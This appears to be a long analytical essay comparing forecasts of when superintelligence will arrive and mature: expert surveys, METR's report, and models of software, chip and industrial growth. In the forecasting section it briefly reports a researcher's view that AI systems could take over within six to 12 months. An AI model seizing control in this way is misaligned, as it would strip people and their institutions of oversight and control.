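Revising a forecast in both directions isn't a fault in itself. If forecasters know which way their next revision will go, they should have made it already. It would be more worrying if the team had kept its 2027 forecast whatever happened.

The size of the revisions is a bigger problem. The December 2025 rebuild moved the date by five years when the world had hardly changed, so an undiscovered mistake in the present model could plausibly shift the date by several years too. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. By November, his median for a harder milestone was close to the early end of that range, so in three months he had come to expect something he had previously thought unlikely, even though his range was very wide. A median such as "May 2027" is useful for comparing sets of assumptions,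 but we shouldn't read it as accurate to the month, or even to the year.

The forecasters' general record is better than this suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with actual progress and finds that most people expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

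That record covers events a few years ahead, and nobody has one for superintelligence. Since August, the team's dates have applied only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Governments or companies could decide to slow it down, and Nardo's review suggests that forecasters are worst at predicting such decisions.

### What other forecasters expect

Dwarkesh Patel said in November that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to TED-AI.

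Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed development down. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. This takeover forecast doesn't give a date for superintelligence, because AI might seize control without being much better than people at everything, and a superintelligence might never try to take over.

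Kokotajlo and colleagues note that by early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The AI Futures Project described Anthropic and OpenAI as the most extreme developers, with dates like 2027 and 2028. These companies see unreleased models, but such expectations also help them raise money. If their five-year forecasts slipped by the same proportion as their six-month ones, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040. Nobody has tested that correction over such a long period.

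Older models based on computing power gave later dates. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and got a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson added AI's help with research and got 2040 for AGI. With newer data on compute and algorithms, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Most revisions to these models have moved the dates earlier, because compute and software both grew faster than the modellers assumed.

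Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks the last stage could be much slower. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2027. In *My AI Opinions*, he then estimates how long it would take to get from there to an AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this takes under two years, 50% under ten, and 75% under 50. On these odds, if the first milestone arrived in 2030, there would be a 25% chance that the second came after 2080.

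In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam disputes the popular idea of a fast takeoff. Doubts about self-improvement don't by themselves give a date for superintelligence, since someone could share them and still expect it in the 2030s from larger training runs and human research. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli considers TED-AI unlikely by the end of 2027.

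| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Medians from May to November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as top experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
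| Heads of three AI companies, by early 2025 | AGI | Within five years |
| GATE | AGI | 2034 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI that produces a century of technology in a year | 50% within ten years of AGI |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | TED-AI | Unlikely in 2027 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the middle column. Patel and Mowshowitz could both be right if a SAR arrived in 2028 and TED-AI in 2029. The real disagreement is about how long it will take to get from AI that is excellent at AI research to AI that is excellent at everything. Lifland and colleagues think this step will probably be short, while Alexander allows that decades could pass between broadly capable AI and something far beyond it.

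### How much depends on one report

Many of the similar forecasts from November were reactions to METR's heavily redacted report, so they are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single influence on their revision. Most of the methods in their table use either METR's estimate of the pace or the staff polls that METR described, so a mistake in the report would affect those methods together.

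Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind within weeks. One of his objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers get more productive would want to give them more chips. He calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That is about a quarter of the acceleration METR found, and METR had already left a fifth to causes other than AI. So this objection weakens METR's conclusion but doesn't overturn it unless experiment compute grew much faster than that. Tadepalli expects the faster growth in experiment compute to matter about as much as AI's help.

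Tadepalli's objection about labour uplift is harder to answer. An uplift of 7, which he had earlier used to explain the acceleration, would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by 10–12%. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may be getting less from AI than Anthropic is. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher to speed up progress by 70%.

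He also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Catching up should have been difficult if AI's help with research were already deciding which company leads. This is weaker evidence, since a company can catch up through better ideas or more chips, and may still be behind on unreleased models.

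METR's report is about AI research, so even if it is entirely correct, it provides no evidence about the step from a SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli thinks people who forecast later dates disagree mostly about this step. The 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is therefore less well supported than the forecast of a SAR in 2027.

Some evidence for early dates comes from outside METR's report. Patel cites Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI's heaviest users of AI, whose daily spending on coding agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. Both figures show how much companies rely on AI, but not how much faster their models improve as a result. Mowshowitz argues that people should have revised their dates months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

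Epoch AI found that progress in public models has accelerated. Two straight trends, the second steeper than the first, fit the data better than the other curves tested, including a hyperbola, which would rise toward infinity at a finite date. This pattern fits a one-off gain from reasoning models at least as well as it fits a feedback loop in which AI keeps speeding up its own improvement.

The team's August forecast is the best guide to what it would have predicted without METR's report. In that forecast, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median for the Automated Coder alone was January 2030. METR's report therefore seems to have brought the SAR forward by more than a year for Kokotajlo and more than two years for Lifland. That is a large change for anyone planning for 2027, but a small one compared with the decades between the earliest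 and latest dates in this section. The filtered simulations will also be tested very soon, since half of them have a SAR by February 2027.

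## Expert surveys and the date of 2050

Larger groups of experts give much later dates than the forecasters in the previous section, often near 2050. But people have used 2050 for different milestones, from AI that can do most jobs to AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Few of the surveys asked about superintelligence, and none of those below asked when it would mature.

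### Earlier dates near 2050

The best-known date near 2050 is 2045, the year Ray Kurzweil gave for the singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He got it by projecting the falling price of computing, not from a survey. He calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He expected AI to match people by 2029, and he repeated both dates in 2024. Of the dates in this section, 2045 comes closest to a forecast of mature superintelligence. However, Kurzweil treated computing power as a measure of intelligence, whereas newer models, such as the AI Futures Model, estimate progress in software and research separately.

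In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups of experts when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The groups' median dates for a 50% chance of this fell between 2040 and 2050. Respondents also gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years, which would put it as late as the 2070s. People who cite this survey for "superintelligence by 2050" are using its date for human-level AI.

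Larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences have since replaced that one. The 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2058, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2060 for people who first answered in 2019. The date differed little between these two groups, but it moved from 2062 to 2076 among some 2016 respondents whom the surveyors questioned again.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered 2,778 researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than the date in the 2022 survey, and ChatGPT came out between the two. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024.

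The single date drawn from thousands of answers also depends on how analysts combine them. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. If three researchers see a 50% chance by 2035, 2050 and 2110 respectively, the median of their dates is 2050, but the average is 2065.

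In 2020, Cotra's median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. She based that estimate on the assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given ability every two to three years. At one halving every two and a half years, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 in ten years. If software efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, it falls by a factor of about 59,000 over the same period. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

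Her model could also give much later dates. It gave only about a 20% chance by 2050 when it combined her estimate of the compute needed with some other inputs predicted by superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Critics often suspect forecasters of choosing dates within their own lifetimes. One reader of Astral Codex Ten who had shared that suspicion later decided the bias had been in the opposite direction.

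### The 2050 median of spring 2026

The most recent forecast of 2050 comes from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did.

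The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. People who quote only "AGI by 2050" leave out the condition. Multiplying the experts' chance for each date by 80% gives a rough overall chance of agreement by that date.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
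|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, by the standards of 2025. It has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Neither definition describes superintelligence, and the two could be met at quite different dates, because the best lawyer in the world is far better than one at the 90th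 percentile.

The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which could lag behind what AI can do. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) describes a worse version of this problem in an earlier question. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would describe AI progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported those shares as probabilities. A panelist who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have been counted as giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The AGI question avoids this mistake because panelists give a probability directly.

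The panel's other answers suggest that experts may expect AI to transform the world before it meets the institute's definition, while it still fails at some occupations. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans, well above the 20% overall chance of AGI by 2039. But the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so a minority with very high expectations could also explain part of the gap.

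The next two surveys were about AI's risks and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the first, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the second, which includes forecasts for 2050. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. These diseases killed 2.5 million people in 2023. Even with rapid progress, the experts evidently don't expect 20 years of very capable AI to eliminate every problem that existing medicine can already reduce.

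### What researchers think of the feedback loop

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers directly whether they expect AI to speed up its own development, which a survey date for AGI doesn't show. They conducted the interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, in August and September 2025 and reported them in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven of the researchers were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

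The interviewers asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and which parts of the idea they doubted. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but in 16 interviews participants gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These answers are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

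The definition participants heard was fairly loose. It described AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", but it also described the result as exponential growth, which can be quite slow. Two people who agreed that an explosion was coming could therefore have had very different speeds in mind.

Seventeen participants expected AI to become very good at coding first and gradually take over research. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought AI could easily generate ideas, but that telling good ones from bad would be hard.

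Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. This may be partly because company researchers see new systems first. One of them recalled objections from two and four years earlier that had "just turned out to be false". But researchers who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies, which have a financial interest in high expectations. Academics face the opposite pressure. One PhD student said that people who raise the subject risk being taken for crackpots. The split therefore doesn't show which group is right.

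These interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. The answers are also over a year old. One company researcher guessed that AI needed five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks, which at four months each would take until spring 2027. By METR's measure, GPT-6 Astra could handle tasks of about that length by November 2026.

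### Why surveys give later dates

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap has no obvious reason. People may think of more obstacles when they imagine replacing a surgeon than when they imagine a list of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes these framing effects as one of the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

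The surveys use stricter milestones, which explains some of the gap between them and the forecasts for 2027–2030. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be excellent at AI research, and it could exist inside one company for some time before anyone else could use it. To meet the institute's definition of AGI, a system has to be for sale, reasonably cheap and good at every kind of office work.

But this explanation doesn't work for TED-AI, which has to beat top experts, not just professionals at the 90th percentile. The AI Futures Project still gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Waiting for a public release and lower prices might add a year or two, but hardly a decade. Most of this gap must be real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, or about how long it would take people to agree that AGI had arrived.

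Survey results also depend on who answers. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. That is 17 years earlier than the panel's median three months later, although the questions differed. People who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to make a career of preparing for it, so this group probably leaned towards earlier dates than AI researchers in general. Conference surveys may have a milder version of this bias, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. But the bias would make the surveys' dates too early, so it can't explain why they are later than the forecasts of 2027–2030.

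The surveys also came before the strongest evidence of acceleration. The panel answered in spring 2026, before an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and METR assessed Anthropic. Even Lifland and colleagues, who follow the evidence closely, moved their dates more than a year earlier between August and November. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 suggests that survey dates can also change quickly.

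In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. Their answers in spring 2026 imply a chance of a little over 40% that the panel will agree by 2050 that AGI exists. The two questions differ, but the wording alone is unlikely to have doubled the figure. Answers to another question were more stable. When the institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale.

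Some respondents may also expect governments to intervene. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows AI development by much, but the institute's question includes no such assumption. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A respondent who thought development might be slowed or stopped should give a later date even if they agreed with the AI Futures Project about the technology.

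### How accurate experts have been

Experts have recently underestimated AI far more often than overestimated it. In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The table compares some of the forecasts Todd scored with others from the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI.

| What people forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
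|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro coding problems by the end of 2030 (experts, late 2025) | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (experts, spring 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
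| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench security tasks, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

The last three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which gives a more favorable picture of forecasters than Todd does. Its forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests, with Cybench as the main exception. They were predicting only a year ahead, though, and forecasters seem to do much worse over longer periods. In August 2025, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel and forecast 97% on FrontierMath for 2030, but AI had already reached 94% by September 2026.

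The experts' coding forecast was less wrong than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had expected for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

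The forecast for mathematics is harder to excuse. Even in 2025, experts disagreed widely about when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. A quarter put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas.

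In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. At the time, AI could complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. Even if that length doubled only every seven months, as the time horizon did from 2019 to 2025, it would reach eight hours by early 2027, in about a fifth of the time the experts allowed. If the experts overestimated the wait for AGI by the same factor, the date of 2050 would become 2031.

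There is little reason to trust this correction. The failed forecasts are less independent than they look, because one better model can raise scores in mathematics, coding and security at the same time. Most of them also concern tasks with answers that a program can check, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. The institute's definition of AGI covers every kind of office work, so the date AGI arrives depends partly on the abilities that have improved more slowly.

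Superintelligence is even further from anything in the forecasters' track record. Someone can predict next year's test scores well by extending a trend, without knowing whether the returns to AI research are above or below 1, or how long AI would take to go from excellent research to excellence at everything else. The record is a good reason to give the early dates more weight than the median expert did in spring 2026, but it doesn't point to a particular year. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who predicted the coding scores best and see what they believe about other questions. Those panelists' dates for AGI would be more informative than the whole panel's median, especially if they gave new ones now.

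## From the first superintelligence to a mature one

Estimating when superintelligence might mature requires working out what would be left to do after it first arrives. The first superintelligence might run on chips designed for earlier systems and have hardly any users outside one company. Its software and chips could still improve a great deal, and people would have to build the computers and power stations to run it widely. Some of this work could take months and some could take decades.

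### Three loops with different speeds

AI could improve itself through three loops. In the software loop, AI researchers find better algorithms and training data, and their company can use the results in its own research almost immediately. In the chip loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them, but somebody has to build the factories before more AI can run on the new chips. In the industrial loop, robots and automated factories make more robots, factories and power stations, including those the chips depend on.

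The table gives rough doubling times. Today's figures for software and chips follow from Genewein and colleagues' growth rates. For industry, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work.

| What doubles | Time today | Time if AI and robots did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | About 8 months | About 1 month at first |
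| Computing power per dollar | About 20 months | No good estimate |
| Physical output | A few decades | 1 to 2 years |

The one-month figure uses Davidson and Houlden's median guess that software progress becomes eight times as fast when AI takes over the research.

The chip loop is hard to estimate because AI would speed up only parts of it. AI could supply the research. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that keeping up Moore's Law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But a new chip factory would still take years to build.

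If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, it will be about 17,000 times as great in 2050 as in 2026. So even if a superintelligence's software reached its limits in the 2030s, better chips could still be improving it in 2050.

### How the loops strengthen one another

Most estimates in earlier sections assume fixed hardware and cover only whether software progress can accelerate on its own. Davidson and colleagues instead model a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. Better software might help design better chips, for example, which can then run more AI researchers. Better technology also raises economic output, some of which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of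 finding new ideas.

Loops that are too weak separately can be strong enough together. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of cumulative research effort brings the following gains:

- Software efficiency rises by 0.7 doublings.
- Chip performance rises by 0.3 doublings.
- Higher output pays for 0.2 doublings more chips.

Progress from software alone would slow down, since its return is below 1. But AI research labour depends on the product of all three quantities, so their doublings add up to 1.2. Each doubling of effort then more than doubles labour, and progress accelerates.

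Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research, plus only 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years. The 5% could matter because the estimates of *r* for software are close to 1, so a small contribution from other sectors could take the total above the threshold.

The six years are less convincing than the general point, because the extra growth from chips can come only after factories are built. Even if the combined loops are strong enough for an explosion, the pace of construction could limit its later stages. Progress could therefore still accelerate if *r* for software were slightly below 1, though the acceleration might take decades instead of months.

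The economists Trammell and Korinek put even more weight on physical production. In their review of growth models, fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, is enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

### How fast industry could grow

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting might include electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. From these figures, Binder calculates that the whole system could double in about a year if robots and chips replaced the workers, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

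The present economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are of little use without people to run them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the shortage of workers. A $30,000 robot working day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder calculates that an automated economy could double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

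Raw materials would slow this growth only slightly at first. Mining is about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have a small effect. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so growth could eventually be faster. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses a progression from AI directing human workers to machines that copy themselves, and then to manufacturing with atomic precision. It also discusses the case for output doubling every week. Growth that fast would soon run into the limits of natural resources, because a year of it would multiply output by about 4.5 million billion.

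Whether superintelligence matures by 2050 depends more on how slowly production grows at first than on how fast it can eventually grow. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations take a lot of equipment to build and the electricity industry is already large.

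Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. It also made 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling only every eight years. If both trends continued, humanoid production would reach ten million a year around 2030, and robotic arm production would reach that level around 2058. Neither trend is a good guide to how fast production would grow with superintelligence, because humanoid production is starting from a tiny base and robotic arms have mostly lacked software that could handle unfamiliar work.

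Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do little to establish how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what an automated economy would need, but not whether AI could operate all of it or whether people would let it.

Binder answers one form of this objection. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. If production doubled every year, that would leave over four years to automate the remaining tasks. This is a good reply if most people can learn those tasks, but it is weaker if they need rare skills or if a law requires a person with a particular licence.

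### Where improvement would level off

Davidson and Houlden's guess for the software ceiling, 6 to 16 factors of ten, is extremely uncertain. The limits on chips are easier to calculate, at least in theory. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. A modern AI chip uses very roughly 10^−12 joules for each arithmetic operation, about 300 million times as much. The room for improvement is smaller than that, because one operation erases many bits, but the laws of physics are unlikely to stop progress before 2050.

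Engineering problems could stop it much sooner. Genewein and colleagues point out that as systems grow, they spend more of their time moving data between memory and processors, or between thousands of chips. Each additional processor then contributes less. New kinds of hardware might solve this, but someone would first have to invent them and build factories to make them.

Total computation also depends on energy supply, which multiplies the gains from efficiency. If chips did 100 times as much computation per joule and data centres had four times as much electricity, total computation could grow 400-fold. Under Binder's schedule, electricity supply would quadruple in six years, though data centres would have to compete for it with all the new factories.

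Physical experiments also limit how fast some research can go. Suppose that developing a new chip material takes ten experiments, each lasting a year and each depending on the result of the one before. The work takes ten years whether there are a hundred AI researchers or a billion. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments, or replace some with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues don't expect simulations to be precise enough for some things, such as the weather, living organisms and economies.

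They also describe a more fundamental obstacle, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, such as force and causality, and may be unable to discover new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. Patel proposed a similar exercise as a test for future AI. If passing such a test required long interaction with the physical world, intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science. But nobody has shown that the barrier exists, and large groups of AIs might far surpass people even if no single AI could get past it.

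### The theoretical endpoint and the routes towards it

There is a theoretical upper limit on intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues call universal AI. It uses a score that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed for any agent, meaning any system that acts and receives rewards:

score of agent π = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over every computable environment μ

*V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates that environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. One that needs a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of one that needs a 20-bit program.

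The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It begins by considering every computable environment it might be in and treats the simpler ones as more likely. It updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and chooses the actions that bring the most reward on average across the environments that are still plausible.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Programs can approximate it better with more computing power, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains. So the theory has no level at which a real superintelligence would be finished. In practice, improvement would probably level off when the next gain cost more than it was worth, which depends on the price of chips and electricity. Improvement might also level off earlier for useful work than for the overall score, which includes a vast number of environments nobody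 cares about.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could all operate at the same time:

- **Scaling** means using more computing power, larger models and more data. It lasts only as long as money, chips and energy keep growing.
- **New paradigms** are fundamentally different designs or training methods, and nobody can predict when researchers will find them.
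- **Groups** of human-level AIs could divide up work and become superintelligent together. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn a million AIs into over 15 billion in three years.
- **Recursive self-improvement** can involve whole groups of AIs, which specialise and use the resources they save to grow further.

A long plateau would be better evidence of maturity if researchers had also searched hard for new paradigms, with AI's help, and found none, because progress that stalled with one approach could resume with another.

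### Whether institutions would set the pace

Even an excellent technology can spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI may be a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this view, even human-level AI might affect society no more than the internet or smartphones did, and slowly enough for people to adapt without great disruption. Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani have also pointed out that much of what institutions do is open-ended work, at which AI lags.

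This view has some support from people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Chan and colleagues accept that even an AI that is better than people at everything might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulations all take time. They give the example of a vaccine, which AI could help design faster but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and give to each recipient.

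Cost is unlikely to hold back adoption for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment in hardware stops growing. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If costs kept falling at that rate after superintelligence arrived, a system that only a government could afford at first would be cheap enough for a small business within about a decade. Demand for the newest and largest systems could keep their prices high, though, especially in competitive fields such as cyber-defence.

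Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by only a few years, which he calls a rounding error next to the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He points out that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. He expects AI workers to fit into the economy more like newly arrived skilled employees than like cars or railways, which needed new infrastructure. The comparison with employees works well for office work but less well for hospitals and courts, where the law often specifies who may make a decision and who is responsible if it goes wrong.

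A stronger reply is that AI could create and run new organisations instead of waiting for existing ones to change. Genewein and colleagues describe fully automated corporations made up of many AIs. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. It could add workers by starting more copies of its AIs. Such a company might compete with an old insurer or engineering firm without persuading anyone there to reorganise.

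This would help most in industries that anyone can enter. A new company could not easily replace a court or an electricity grid, and it would still need permission to build a power station. There is also little evidence yet that AI can run an organisation. Binder compares watching Anthropic's Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. A superintelligence would presumably do far better, since it must surpass people at running organisations, among other tasks. The main delays after superintelligence arrives would therefore come from laws, construction and people's reluctance to hand over decisions.

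### Slowing down on purpose

Every date in this section would be later if governments or companies slowed AI down. Toby Ord lists several ways to do this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, including limits on how much capabilities may increase each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement.

A two-year pause before the first superintelligence arrives would delay its arrival, and probably maturity, by about two years. A speed limit might hardly change the date of arrival but greatly lengthen the period between arrival and maturity. For example, if regulators held software progress to a tenfold gain a year, reaching the top of Davidson and Houlden's range would take 16 years, however many AI researchers there were. Restrictions on use, such as a ban on AI doctors, would delay maturity by slowing adoption.

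Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion before one starts, because AI could progress faster than laws normally change. They also want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their systems are improving. Their co-authors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so some people in the industry support such measures.

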